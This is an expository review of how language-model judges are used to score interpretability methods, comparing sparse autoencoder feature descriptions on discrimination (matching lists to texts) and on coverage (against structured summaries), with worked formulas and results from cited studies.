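# Using a language model to compare interpretability methods: discrimination, coverage and the reliability of the judge

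## Feature descriptions and the model that grades them

Interpretability research studies what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. A language model converts text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and transforms them layer by layer to predict the next word. These numbers have no labels, so one family of methods breaks them down into thousands of components, called features, and gives each a short English phrase, such as "poetry" or "legal terms". Two methods will usually produce different lists of phrases for the same text, and researchers increasingly ask another language model to judge which list is better. They may ask the judge to identify which of several texts a list came from, which tests discrimination, or to rate how completely the list describes its text, which tests coverage. A method that does better on one test can do worse on the other.

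### Features, autoencoders and explainers

Many of the network's individual neurons, each of which contributes one number, are hard to label, though they are the obvious components to try. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a small language model with a neuron that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text, a mixture that no short phrase fits. A common hypothesis, called superposition, is that a network represents more properties than it has neurons, so it spreads each property over many neurons that also help represent other properties.

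A feature is then a direction in the space of activations, that is, a particular weighted combination of neurons, which researchers treat as standing for one property of the input. Bricken and colleagues write the activation vector x at a given token (a word or piece of a word) as

x ≈ b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

where dᵢ is the direction of feature i, fᵢ(x) is how strongly that feature is active at the token, and b is a constant offset. For any one token nearly all the fᵢ(x) are zero, so a few features account for the whole vector.

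A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that learns these directions. Its encoder turns x into the strengths fᵢ(x), and its decoder multiplies each direction by its strength and adds the results to approximate x as x̂. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) trained SAEs to minimise ‖x − x̂‖² + α‖c‖₁, where c is the list of strengths. The first term penalises poor reconstruction, and the second penalises the sum of the strengths, which pushes most of them to zero. Some newer SAEs limit the number of nonzero strengths instead. For example, a BatchTopK SAE keeps only the largest strengths across a batch, an average of k per input, and sets the rest to zero.

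Neither objective includes meaning, so someone has to work out after training what, if anything, each numbered direction in the dictionary stands for. In practice a language model, called the explainer, does this. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, ran the model under study over ten million tokens of text, recorded where each feature was active, and showed the explainer 40 excerpts per feature with the active tokens emphasised. For one feature, the excerpts included "will return to about its", "want to quickly circle back" and "were forced to retreat", and the explainer described it roughly as "prepositions and verbs of directional movement or change, often a return or reversal". Such a phrase is called a feature description, and it is a guess from a few dozen examples. Paulo and colleagues found that showing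 the explainer only the strongest examples gives concise descriptions that miss the feature's weaker uses, while showing it examples from every level of activation can give descriptions too broad to mean much.

### Scoring one description at a time

Researchers used to make and check such guesses by hand. In the work of Bricken and colleagues, one author scored 412 ranges of activation from 162 features and neurons, without knowing which were features and which were neurons. The team trusted no metric more than this human judgment, but called the procedure labour intensive. The dictionary they examined most closely had 4,096 features, and their largest had 131,072.

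An automated alternative already existed in *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, May 2023), which used GPT-4 both to explain the neurons of GPT-2, an older and smaller model, and to score the explanations. GPT-4 first wrote an explanation of a neuron from excerpts on which the neuron was active. Then, given only the explanation and some text, it predicted how active the neuron would be at each token. The explanation's score was the correlation between predicted and actual activations. Most explanations scored poorly. OpenAI reported more than 1,000 neurons with a score of at least 0.8, out of 307,200, and acknowledged that GPT-4's explanations were worse than those of humans. But the procedure covered every neuron in the model, which would have been impractical for human annotators.

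Because a computer can produce this score for any direction, researchers were also using it within the year to compare ways of choosing directions. Cunningham and colleagues scored 150 features from each of several methods, comparing SAE features with the model's default axes, random directions, and two standard statistical decompositions, principal and independent component analysis. The SAE features scored far better in the early layers, about the same as independent components in layer 4, and hardly better than the alternatives in the last layer. Individual scores were modest. The description "legal terms and court case references" got 0.19, and one about the letter W got 0.55. Bricken and colleagues ran a similar comparison with Claude, Anthropic's language model, as both explainer and judge, and features scored well above neurons. In this case, at least, the automated score agreed with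 their human annotator, who had given features a median rating of 12 and neurons 0.

The 2023 procedure is now known as simulation. A language model reads a description and predicts the feature's strength at every token of a text, and the description's score is the correlation between the predicted and true strengths. Bricken and colleagues estimated that simulating 100,000 features on a single context of 4,096 tokens would cost between $12,500 and $25,000 at the prices of the time. Paulo and colleagues argued that simulation is also more detailed than it needs to be, because a feature is inactive almost everywhere and most of the information lies in whether it is active at all. They proposed several cheaper scores, two of which are now common. In detection, the judge reads whole excerpts and decides for each one whether the feature is active anywhere in it. In fuzzing, certain tokens in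 the excerpts are marked, and the judge decides whether the feature is active on those tokens. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026), detection is a yes/no question about whether an excerpt contains at least one token the feature would fire on, and fuzzing places the marked tokens between « and ». The two scores can differ, since a description that names the right words but not the contexts in which they count will do well on fuzzing and less well on detection.

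Simulation, detection and fuzzing each score how well one description predicts where one feature is active. To compare two SAEs, a researcher averages the scores over a sample of features from each. *SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark suite for SAEs, does this with a form of detection in which the judge, GPT-4o-mini, sorts 14 text sequences per feature. In *Beyond Token Scale*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) give the judge four contexts where the feature is active and four where it is not. Their score is the harmonic mean of the share of active contexts the judge accepts and the share of inactive contexts it rejects, so a description vague enough to fit all eight scores zero. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) describe scores of this kind as the main instrument for comparing SAEs, but find them less sensitive to the SAE's architecture than to incidental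 choices in the scoring pipeline.

### Comparing whole lists

Someone trying to understand a particular text reads a list of features, and that list may not be useful even if each feature scores well individually. In *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) ran a standard SAE on an outline for a blog post about the functional safety of cars. One of the features it returned had the description "The word 'design' and its inflected forms". A judge should have little trouble predicting where that feature is active, but a reader learns almost nothing about the outline from it.

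Averaging is also a problem because a plain average counts every feature equally, even though some are used far more than others. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, examined hundreds of SAEs with 4,000 to 128,000 features each and found that the ten most frequently active features accounted for a median of 7.8% of all activation on an input. The features that contributed most were also systematically less interpretable. An SAE can therefore have a respectable average even if the features that appear most often have poor descriptions.

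The alternative is to compare methods text by text, judging which method's whole list describes a given text better. Der and colleagues built their evaluation on this comparison. Using Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, an openly available chat model, and LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of conversations between people and chatbots, they trained three types of SAE, each with 32,768 features and a sparsity setting of k = 128. The standard per-token SAE reconstructs the activation at each token. The turn-averaged SAE reconstructs the mean activation over a whole turn of the conversation, x̄ = (1/|T|) Σₜ xₜ, because averaging should remove whatever is specific to single tokens and leave topic, style and behaviour. In the nested SAE, half of the features are trained to reconstruct the turn's mean, while the full set reconstructs the activation at each token. The per-token and nested SAEs encode a turn token by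 token, so each feature's activations must be pooled, or combined across tokens into one number. Der and colleagues tried both the sum and the maximum for each of these SAEs, which makes five configurations with the turn-averaged SAE, which needs no pooling.

One assistant turn in the chat data reads: "The highest number below 100 that does not contain the digit 9 is 95." (It should be 88.) At layer 19 of Qwen, about 70% of the way through the network, each token of this sentence has a vector of 3,584 numbers. The per-token SAE encodes each vector separately, and about 128 of its 32,768 features are active for each one. Twenty tokens would give about 2,560 activations, many of them from the same features.

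Pooling reduces each feature's strengths across tokens to one value, and the 128 features with the highest values make up the list. The choice of pooling rule affects the ranking. For example, if a feature for numerical reasoning has strength 1 on ten tokens and a feature for the word "digit" has strength 6 on one token, the first ranks higher by sum (10 to 6) but the second ranks higher by maximum (6 to 1).

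The turn-averaged SAE averages the vectors first and encodes the mean once. This gives a different result from encoding each token and averaging afterwards, because the encoder discards every feature outside its budget. A faint but constant property, such as the tone of an answer, can fall outside the budget at every token but within it for the mean, where the token-specific signals have partly cancelled out. Feeding the mean to a per-token SAE does not have the same effect. When Der and colleagues tried this, the squared reconstruction error was 0.355 of the squared size of the activations, compared with 0.162 on the single tokens for which that SAE was trained and 0.097 for the turn-averaged SAE on the same means.

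The explainer, Claude, wrote a description of each feature from the 25 examples that most activate it. For the sentence about 95, the turn-averaged list contains "Incorrect answers to digit-exclusion number puzzles". This description is strangely narrow, but it fits the text on which the feature is most active. One example wrongly gives 4449 as the highest number below 5555 without a 5, and another wrongly gives 99 as the highest number below 100 without a 9. The per-token list, pooled by sum, contains "Digit sum calculations and numerology number sequences" and another entry on numerical reasoning, but Der and colleagues found nothing in it about the answer being wrong. The nested SAE's list does have an entry for incorrect answers to puzzles.

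In the last step, Claude Sonnet 4.6 acts as the judge. It sees the phrases but no activations. To test discrimination, it also gets a set of candidate texts, and to test coverage, it gets a structured summary, which is a fixed set of fields that a language model has filled in for the text. It answers with the number of a text or the name of the better list. Der and colleagues picked the sentence about 95 by hand because the lists differ so clearly, so it cannot count as evidence for any of the SAEs. The evidence comes from 2,000 turns that were not used in training. Five configurations form ten pairs, so comparing every pair on every turn requires 20,000 verdicts, each on two lists of up to 128 phrases. The three dictionaries behind the lists have 98,304 features in total. Human readers could check a sample of this work but could hardly do all of it. The drawback of automating it is that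 Claude models write the descriptions and the summaries and also grade the result.

Per-text comparison has not replaced the older approach. Wang and colleagues cite the turn-averaged work and train SAEs on averages over spans of 32 to 512 tokens, but they still had their judge grade descriptions one feature at a time.

### Four forms of the judge's task

Whichever unit researchers choose, they have to turn their question into a task with a definite answer format. Four formats are in use, and the last column of the table gives the average result a judge would get by guessing blindly.

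| Form | One-line example | Blind guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Matching | Here are a list of descriptions and ten texts. Which text did the list come from? | 10% correct |
| Pairwise choice | Here are a summary of a text and two lists. Which list describes the text more completely? | each list wins 50% |
| Ranking | Here are the same summary and five lists. Put the lists in order from best to worst. | average rank of 3 |
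| Rating | Here are a new description of a feature and a reference description. How similar are they, from 1 to 5? | depends on how the judge uses the scale |

Der and colleagues used the first three. The rating example follows *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025), in which GPT-4.1-mini compares a predicted description with an existing one. The prompt includes worked examples to anchor the scale. "Mentions of dogs and cats" against "references to farm animals" should get a 2, and "mentions of jazz musicians and concerts" against "references to music" should get a 4. The judge must also choose 5 when in doubt between 4 and 5, which can only raise the average. Ratings from different prompts are therefore hard to compare, even for the same descriptions.

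Unlike the other three, matching has an answer that the researcher knows beforehand, because the list came from one of the ten texts. Anyone can therefore count the wrong matches. When a judge prefers one list to another, ranks it second or gives it a 4, there is no known answer to check against, so the researcher needs another reason to trust the verdict.

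## Discrimination: picking out the right text

The matching test gives discrimination an exact definition. Let L(t) be the list of descriptions that a method produces for a text t. The judge receives L(t) and a set C of m texts, one of which is t, and names the text that the list seems to describe. Discrimination is the share of correct answers over N texts:

D = (1/N) Σᵢ 1[judge(L(tᵢ), Cᵢ) = tᵢ]

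Here 1[…] equals 1 when the judge is right and 0 otherwise. A judge that guesses at random scores 1/m on average. D depends on the descriptions, the judge and the other texts in C, so a score such as 95% means little unless the reader knows what those other texts were.

### The ten-way test

Der and colleagues ran this test on their 2,000 held-out turns. For each turn, Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the descriptions from one configuration and ten candidate texts (the turn itself and nine random distractors), then had to pick the one the descriptions matched. They repeated this for all five configurations, giving 10,000 trials.

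| Configuration | Correct matches |
|---|---|
| Per-token, maximum | 95.0% |
| Per-token, sum | 87.0% |
| Turn-averaged | 73.9% |
| Nested, sum | 70.6% |
| Nested, maximum | 57.3% |
| Blind guessing | 10% |

With 2,000 turns, sampling error is about one percentage point either way for the top score and about two for the lower ones. This leaves some doubt only about the order of the turn-averaged SAE and the nested SAE pooled by sum, which are 3.3 points apart. The per-token SAE pooled by maximum leads by a wide margin. The judge errs on one in twenty of its lists, compared with more than one in four from the turn-averaged SAE.

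Der and colleagues attribute the result to rare, specific words. Pooling by maximum puts a feature for such a word in the list even if the word occurs only once, and this helps identify the text because few other texts contain the word. Pooling by sum favours features that fit more texts, and the turn-averaged SAE loses most word-specific detail in the averaging.

The nested SAE is a useful check on this account. About 99% of the features in its lists come from the half that learned to reconstruct the turn's mean, so Der and colleagues regard it as effectively a turn-averaged SAE with half the capacity. If pooling by maximum helps only by bringing out word-specific features, it should not help the nested SAE. It lowers the nested SAE's score by 13.3 points, while raising the per-token SAE's by 8. It is less clear why the drop is so large. A turn-level feature's peak on a single token may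 be mostly noise, in which case ranking by peaks would fill the list with features that have little to do with the turn. Deleting the word-specific descriptions from the per-token lists and running the match again would test the word-specific explanation more directly.

The paper describes the task slightly inconsistently. In its overview, the features are used to pick out the correct summary, but in the account of the method, the judge chooses among texts. These would be different tests, because the prompt for the structured summaries rules out quoting or paraphrasing the turn. For a turn comparing apples and oranges, the summary gives the topic as the "comparative characteristics of two common fruits". A feature for the word "apple" clearly identifies that turn but only loosely matches that summary. The account with texts is more detailed and also fits the explanation, since word-specific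 lists would probably have had much less of an advantage if the judge had been matching summaries.

### How the number of candidates changes the score

The choice of ten candidates is arbitrary, and it affects the size of the gap between two methods. Signal detection theory, a standard model of perceptual choice, gives a rough estimate of this effect. Suppose the judge forms an impression of how well the list fits each candidate and picks the one that seems to fit best. The strength of this impression is normally distributed with standard deviation 1, and its mean is 0 for distractors and d′ for the true text. A larger d′ means that the list points more clearly to its text.

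If the true text makes an impression of strength x, a single distractor falls below it with probability Φ(x), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. All m − 1 distractors fall below it with probability Φ(x)^(m−1), provided they are independent. Averaging over the possible values of x gives the probability of a correct match:

P = ∫ φ(x − d′) Φ(x)^(m−1) dx

where φ is the normal density. With d′ = 0 this is 1/m, the guessing rate. Solving it for m = 10 gives d′ ≈ 3.42 for an accuracy of 95.0% and d′ ≈ 2.22 for 73.9%. Putting these values back into the formula with other values of m predicts the accuracy with fewer or more candidates.

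| | d′ | 2 candidates | 10 candidates (measured) | 100 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-token, maximum | 3.42 | 99% | 95.0% | 80% |
| Turn-averaged | 2.22 | 94% | 73.9% | 40% |

The first and last columns of percentages are illustrative, not findings. They assume that distractors are independent and equally difficult, and that a judge reads a hundred texts as carefully as ten. But they show how much the gap between methods depends on the number of candidates. The same two SAEs, with the same descriptions, would be 5 points apart with two candidates, 21 with ten and 40 with a hundred. A researcher who ran only the two-candidate test could fairly report that both methods identify their texts almost perfectly.

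### Distractors on the same topic

Adding more distractors of the same kind cannot change the order of the two methods in that calculation, because it lowers both scores together. Using a different kind of distractor could. Random texts from a large collection of conversations are mostly about different topics, so a judge can often find the match from the topic alone.

Suppose the judge can learn only the topic from a list, and 2% of the texts in the collection share that topic. The judge discards every candidate on another topic and guesses among the rest. Its expected accuracy is (1 − 0.98¹⁰)/(10 × 0.02), or 91%. If all nine distractors share the topic, accuracy falls to 10%. These numbers are again only an illustration, but they show that a list can score above 90% without containing anything specific to its text.

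Der and colleagues used only random distractors, so it is unknown how their five configurations would perform with harder ones. The result would depend on what the distractors have in common with the true text. If they share its topic, the per-token SAE might extend its lead, because two texts on investing in shares still differ in their words. Lists that record something other than words have the advantage when the distractors use the same words as the true text. For example, if the turn that wrongly answers 95 to the number puzzle were paired with a copy that gives the correct answer, 88, the texts would differ in one number, and the per-token list of words and topics would fit both equally well. The turn-averaged list also records that the answer is wrong, so it could tell the texts apart if the feature behind that entry really is inactive on correct answers.

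In *Circuits Updates*, a collection of preliminary results from Anthropic's interpretability team, Lindsey, Cunningham and Conerly (2024) described two tests for single features that use pairs of nearly identical texts. The contrastive test starts from a list of concepts, such as photosynthesis, sarcasm and imbalanced parentheses in code. For each concept, the researchers prompt for two sentences that are as similar as possible, except that only the first involves the concept. They then find features that are active on only one sentence of the pair, and the judge has to pick that sentence. They had noticed that an apparent "flower" feature might be active on a description of one kind of flower but not another, a fault that random texts would seldom expose.

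In their sorting test, the judge gets one text and two features and decides which feature the text is more likely to activate. The team used this test because SAEs contain clusters of features that appear to stand for the same concept but are active in different contexts. In both tests the judge, Claude 3 Haiku, saw examples of text on which a feature was active and no description, so a wrong answer could not be caused by a poor description from the explainer. The team used the tests to compare several SAE designs. The newer designs beat the older standard one, but the team thought the tests probably lacked the resolution to separate the newer ones from each other.

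### Testing one description at a time

Most current work tests discrimination one feature at a time, usually by detection. Paulo and colleagues treat a description as a binary classifier that should separate texts that activate the feature from texts that don't. They also tried a version without a chat model as the judge. It uses the description as a search query, and a small embedding model measures how close each text is to the query. This is very similar to the matching test, except that the query describes one feature instead of a whole text.

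Inactive texts, or negatives, play the same role as distractors in the matching test, and they too are usually random. Van der Ben and colleagues drew ten random inactive sentences per feature. *Kronecker Factorization Improves Efficiency and Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) used up to 64 active and 64 inactive texts. One feature in that paper is active on words such as "said", "told" and "statement", and the explainer described it as "Structural elements in discourse, including speech attribution, prepositional phrases, and formal contextual markers". This description got a detection score of 0.84, even though almost any paragraph of English contains a prepositional phrase.

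Random negatives make the test easy to pass because few of them fit even a broad description. According to Paulo and colleagues, a typical feature is active on less than 0.01% of contexts. Suppose a description fits 1% of contexts, including all the active ones. At most one in a hundred of the contexts it fits will activate the feature, so the description is nearly useless for predicting when the feature is active. But fifty random negatives will include, on average, only 0.5 texts that fit it. The judge will therefore accept every active text and reject almost every negative, and the description will get a nearly perfect score. To detect this problem, a test needs negatives drawn from that 1%.

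One way to find such texts is to have a language model write them, as *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) does. For a feature that supposedly stands for reasoning, the model writes texts that contain no reasoning but are meant to activate the feature anyway. It also rewrites passages that activated the feature, keeping the reasoning but changing the vocabulary and style, to see whether the feature stops activating. The researchers then run every text through the model under study and measure whether the feature is active, so they don't have to assume that the texts work as intended.

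McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, proposes taking negatives from other features to address a different problem, which is that one description can be accurate for many features. He counted the labels that human experts had written for 722 features of two small models and found only 235 distinct ones. The most common, "plural nouns", was used for 101 features. On average, a label provides 6.65 of the 9.50 bits needed to identify a feature, which leaves about seven candidates. If two features are active on the same texts and have the same description, a detection test must give both the same score, even if that score is excellent.

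McCann's remedy, discrimination scoring, compares a feature f with each of the features that tend to be active on the same texts. For each such neighbour g, the judge reads one text on which only f is active and one on which only g is active, and should rate the first as the better fit for f's description. A description that fits both features equally well scores about 0.5, however well it predicts f against random text. McCann uses "discrimination" to mean telling features apart, while in the ten-way test it means telling texts apart. The two are connected because two quite different texts can produce similar lists if many features are labelled "plural nouns".

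McCann did not run his score, and his count probably overstates the problem for an ordinary dictionary. Nearly all of the fifteen most common labels in his data concern grammatical number or gender, which suggests that the experts were labelling a narrow selection of features. Many of the duplicates are also in different layers or models, where we would expect several features for plural nouns.

A test similar to his does have results. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) studies a problem with training SAEs. In many models a few outlier values, the massive activations, are so large that a single direction accounts for 70 to 99.9% of the variance in the activations, and SAEs use some of their features to reconstruct it. Two SAEs trained from different random starting points do this with different features. The proposed remedy, bypass, removes that direction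 before training and adds it back afterwards. Delisle and Tan ran a detection test on eight models to find out whether bypass leads to better descriptions.

The test used the 100 features from each SAE whose removal most damages the model's predictions, plus 100 active features chosen at random. One language model, the explainer, wrote a one-sentence description of each feature. Another, the judge, read the description and a short excerpt and answered whether the feature was active at the excerpt's last token. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and Mistral-Small-24B-Instruct alternated between the two roles. Each feature had up to 50 excerpts where it was active, 50 random excerpts where it was inactive, and up to 50 harder negatives, where it was inactive but another feature with a similar direction was active.

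The score is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that the judge's confidence in "yes" is higher for a randomly chosen active excerpt than for a randomly chosen inactive one. It is therefore the same quantity as accuracy with two candidates (m = 2 in the formula above), and chance is 0.5.

With Qwen as the explainer, the AUROC for the random sample of features from standard SAEs averages 0.79 over the eight models against random negatives and 0.68 against the harder ones. With Mistral, the averages are 0.76 and 0.68. Measured from chance (0.5), about a third of the descriptions' apparent success comes from the random negatives being easy. Even the harder negatives are only excerpts on which a similar feature is active, not text written to deceive the judge.

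For the 100 most important features, harder negatives change the gap between the methods' scores, as seen in three of the eight models. Each cell gives the standard SAE first and bypass second.

| Model | Explainer | Random negatives | Harder negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Qwen | 0.470 / 0.727 | 0.411 / 0.633 |
| GPT-2 | Mistral | 0.665 / 0.715 | 0.629 / 0.619 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Qwen | 0.521 / 0.722 | 0.509 / 0.629 |
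| Qwen-2.5-7B | Mistral | 0.586 / 0.699 | 0.625 / 0.621 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen | 0.835 / 0.742 | 0.780 / 0.599 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral | 0.831 / 0.733 | 0.779 / 0.581 |

On Qwen-2.5-7B with Mistral as the explainer, bypass leads the standard SAE by 0.113 against random negatives, with a 95% interval from 0.064 to 0.158. This lead disappears against the harder negatives, as does the smaller lead on GPT-2. Delisle and Tan give intervals only for the random negatives, so the standard SAE's tiny advantages in the last column are best read as ties. On Llama-3.1-8B, bypass does worse than the standard SAE, and the harder negatives roughly double its deficit. With Qwen as the explainer, however, bypass keeps a clear lead on both GPT-2 and Qwen-2.5-7B whichever negatives are used. The conclusion that bypass improves descriptions in the affected models is therefore fairly safe with Qwen as the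 explainer, but depends on the negatives with Mistral.

A low score in such a test may mean that the explainer missed the pattern or that there is no pattern to describe. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) separates these two cases by leaving out the description. A language model reads five texts and has to find the one that does not activate the feature, which it can do only if the other four visibly have something in common. High scores can also mislead, because *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* found that the negatives can sometimes be recognised without the description.

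### One telling description among 128

Scoring whole lists and scoring single descriptions can lead to opposite verdicts on the same material. A list of 128 descriptions for the turn about the number puzzle might contain one good description, "the highest number that does not contain a given digit", and 127 wrong ones about chemical compounds, wedding speeches, Python errors and so on. When the judge compares this list with the turn and nine random texts, it will very likely choose the turn, because the turn contains exactly what the one good description mentions.

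To see why the false descriptions do so little damage, picture an ideal judge that treats the descriptions d₁, …, d₁₂₈ as independent pieces of evidence. It prefers the true text t to a distractor s if the following sum is positive:

Σᵢ [log P(dᵢ | t) − log P(dᵢ | s)]

A description that fits neither text is about equally improbable for both, so its term is close to zero. A false description does harm only if it fits a distractor, as the one about wedding speeches would if a distractor were a toast. If none of them does, a list that is 99% wrong can score 100% over many turns. The same list would do much worse if each description were scored separately. If the 127 are wrong about their features in general, and not just on this turn, each has an AUROC of about 0.5, so the average is only 0.504 even if the last one scores perfectly.

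Conversely, a list of descriptions can contain nothing false and still barely help the judge pick out the right text. Der and colleagues print per-token descriptions such as "Informational prose tokens in structured factual assistant responses" and "Broad assistant response tokens across diverse helpful content". A list of 128 such phrases could be true of an entire turn, but it would also be true of most of the other candidates, so the judge would do little better than guess.

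## Coverage: describing the whole text

Coverage measures how much of the text a list of descriptions accounts for. In the matching test, one distinctive description can make up for 127 wrong ones, but such a list is nearly useless as an account of the text. A reader would learn that the turn concerns a digit puzzle, but nothing true about its length, its tone or the mistake in its answer.

Suppose a text has the characteristics a₁, …, aₘ, and let s(a, d) be a number from 0 to 1 for how well the description d expresses the characteristic a. The coverage of a list L is then

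C(L) = (1/m) Σⱼ max s(aⱼ, d), with the maximum over all descriptions d in L

Each characteristic counts once, through the description that best expresses it. Coverage differs from accuracy, the share of descriptions that are true of the text, and from redundancy, the share of true descriptions that one could delete without lowering coverage.

Suppose a chatbot writes a short paragraph that compares apples with oranges and gets a fact wrong, and we count four characteristics: the subject, the comparison, the brevity and the error. The list "facts about fruit", "facts about fruit and vegetables", "informational content about fruit" is entirely accurate, but it covers only the subject, and two of its three entries are redundant. A list with one good description of each characteristic, plus "Python error messages" and "wedding speeches", covers all four characteristics but is only 67% accurate.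 Der and colleagues measured only coverage. Zhang and Wang distinguish two similar properties when they evaluate a whole dictionary: completeness requires a feature for every concept, and non-redundancy requires no more than one feature per concept.

Computing coverage requires deciding which characteristics to count. Board games have a natural list, which Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) used in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* to define an earlier metric, also called coverage, for SAEs trained on models of chess and Othello. For chess, the list has 768 properties, one for each combination of 64 squares and 12 kinds of piece, such as a knight on f3. For each property, they find the feature whose activity best predicts it and score the prediction by F1, then average the scores over all properties. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (how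 often the property is present when the feature is active) and recall (how often the feature is active when the property is present). A feature that is also active on boards without the property therefore scores lower, so the metric partly measures accuracy.

The second metric from Karvonen and colleagues rebuilds each position from all the reliable features at once and compares the result with the true board. *From States to Dynamics* (2026), a later study of Othello, also reports both kinds of score, using 192 properties for the first. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that, even with a known board, the metrics are sensitive to researchers' preconceptions, because researchers choose which properties to look for. That choice matters more for ordinary text, which has no board to check against.

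### The structured summary

Der and colleagues left this choice to Claude Sonnet 4.6, asking it to design a schema for summarising a chatbot's turn. It produced 24 fields in five groups, then filled in every field with a short phrase for each held-out turn. The last column of the table shows one value from each group for their worked example, a paragraph on apples and oranges.

| Group | Fields | Value in the example |
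|---|---|---|
| Content | domain, topic, factuality, concreteness, quantitative content, temporality | Quantitative content: "No numbers, measurements, or data of any kind" |
| Form | text type, language, structure, linguistic sophistication | Text type: "Short expository prose paragraph" |
| Voice | tone, emotional engagement, persona, perspectivity, certainty, valence | Tone: "Matter-of-fact and slightly instructional" |
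| Function | intent, audience level, rhetorical strategy, scope and depth, interactivity | Rhetorical strategy: "Point-by-point comparison using transitional connectors" |
| Meta | contextuality, epistemic signals, creativity | Creativity: "Highly formulaic" |

Perspectivity is the point of view, valence is the attitude towards the subject matter, and contextuality is how far the turn depends on the earlier conversation. The paragraph includes the claim that cooks typically use oranges in savoury dishes, and the factuality field includes a note that some assertions are inaccurate. The summary does not give the claim because of the ban on quoting and paraphrasing.

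Ten of the 24 values contain "no" or "not". For example, the turn has no data, disclaimers, historical orientation or mixing of languages. These are legitimate facts about a text, but they are hard for a feature list to express because an explainer names what a feature's examples have in common, which is usually something present in them. Many fields may therefore have no true counterpart in any of the lists.

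### Three tests of coverage

Der and colleagues used this summary in three tests, two of which rely on a judge. In the 20,000 pairwise trials, the judge picks the more complete of two lists of equal length, shown in random order. In the five-way test, it ranks all five lists at once.

The third test replaces the judge with a calculation. An embedding model, Qwen3-Embedding-8B, converts each field and each description into a vector, and phrases with similar meanings should get vectors that point in similar directions. The score is high if every field has descriptions close to it. Der and colleagues added this test because the judge's verdicts were sensitive to how they prompted it.

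| Configuration | Pairwise: average win rate | Five-way: mean rank | Embedding similarity (k = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn-averaged | 87.9% | 2.03 | 0.663 |
| Per-token, maximum | 67.0% | 2.47 | 0.617 |
| Per-token, sum | 60.2% | 2.36 | 0.647 |
| Nested, sum | 31.5% | 3.36 | 0.658 |
| Nested, maximum | 3.4% | 4.79 | 0.640 |

The turn-averaged SAE comes first in all three. It beats the max-pooled per-token SAE, which was the best at identifying its text, on 79.7% of turns, with a sampling error of just under two percentage points either way. In the five-way test, the judge ranks it first on 44% of turns, compared with 20% expected from random ranking.

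The embedding measure and the judge both rank the turn-averaged SAE first, but they mostly disagree about the other configurations, ordering only two of the six remaining pairs the same way. The nested SAE pooled by sum is second by embedding, 0.005 behind the winner, though it wins under a third of its pairwise comparisons. The judge almost never prefers the nested SAE pooled by maximum, yet that configuration has a higher embedding score than the per-token SAE pooled by maximum. Its descriptions may well resemble the fields in wording without being true of the turn, which a judge could detect but a similarity score could not. The embedding test therefore supports the claim that turn-averaged features have the best coverage, but it offers little support for the rest of the judge's ranking.

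### How the embedding measure works

The similarity of two vectors in this test is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. Let fⱼ be the vector of the j-th field, dᵢ the vector of the i-th description, and Tₖ(j) the set of the k descriptions closest to field j. The score for one turn is

Cₖ = (1/24) Σⱼ (1/k) Σ cos(fⱼ, dᵢ), with the inner sum over the descriptions i in Tₖ(j)

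With k = 1, this is the general formula for coverage, with cosine similarity measuring how well a description expresses a characteristic. A small example uses made-up similarities between three fields of the apples-and-oranges summary and four descriptions.

| Description | Domain: food and nutrition | Text type: short expository paragraph | Quantitative content: no numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Facts about food and cooking" | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
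| "Short explanatory paragraphs" | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.45 |
| "The word 'apple'" | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| "Numerical measurements" | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.75 |

For k = 1, the highest values in the three columns are 0.80, 0.85 and 0.75, and the score is their mean, 0.80. For k = 2, the two highest values in each column average 0.70, 0.65 and 0.60, so the score is 0.65. The score falls because a larger k requires several descriptions near each field. The real scores also fall, with the turn-averaged SAE going from 0.681 at k = 1 to 0.651 at k = 5. The five configurations rank in the same order at all four values of k that Der and colleagues tried (1, 2, 3 and 5).

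The measure closely resembles the recall half of a well-known metric for machine translation. *BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) compares a candidate sentence with a reference sentence word by word. Recall matches every word of the reference to its most similar word in the candidate and averages the similarities, much as Der and colleagues match every field to its closest descriptions. Precision matches every word of the candidate to the reference, so material with no counterpart in the reference lowers the score. BERTScore combines recall and precision, but the coverage measure has no equivalent of precision.

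Recall alone is often good enough for evaluating translation. In six of the seven language pairs into English that Zhang and colleagues tested, recall had a correlation of at least 0.986 with human ratings of the translation systems. For the seventh, Turkish to English, the correlation was 0.054 for recall and 0.791 for precision, but that comparison had only five systems, so a single unusual one could account for the result. Padding is also limited in translation, because a translation much longer than its source looks wrong, while a list of feature descriptions has no such limit.

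The size of the gap between 0.663 and 0.617 is hard to interpret because embeddings give even unrelated sentences some similarity. To account for this in BERTScore, Zhang and colleagues measured the average score b for random pairs of sentences and rescaled each score R to (R − b)/(1 − b). Rescaling keeps the scores in the same order but shows how much of each is due to content. For the coverage test, the natural baseline would be the score of each list against the summaries of other turns, which Der and colleagues do not report. If it were 0.5, the two scores would become 0.33 and 0.23, a considerable gap. If it were 0.6, they would become 0.16 and 0.04, and the per-token list would hardly match the summary of its own turn better than those of other turns.

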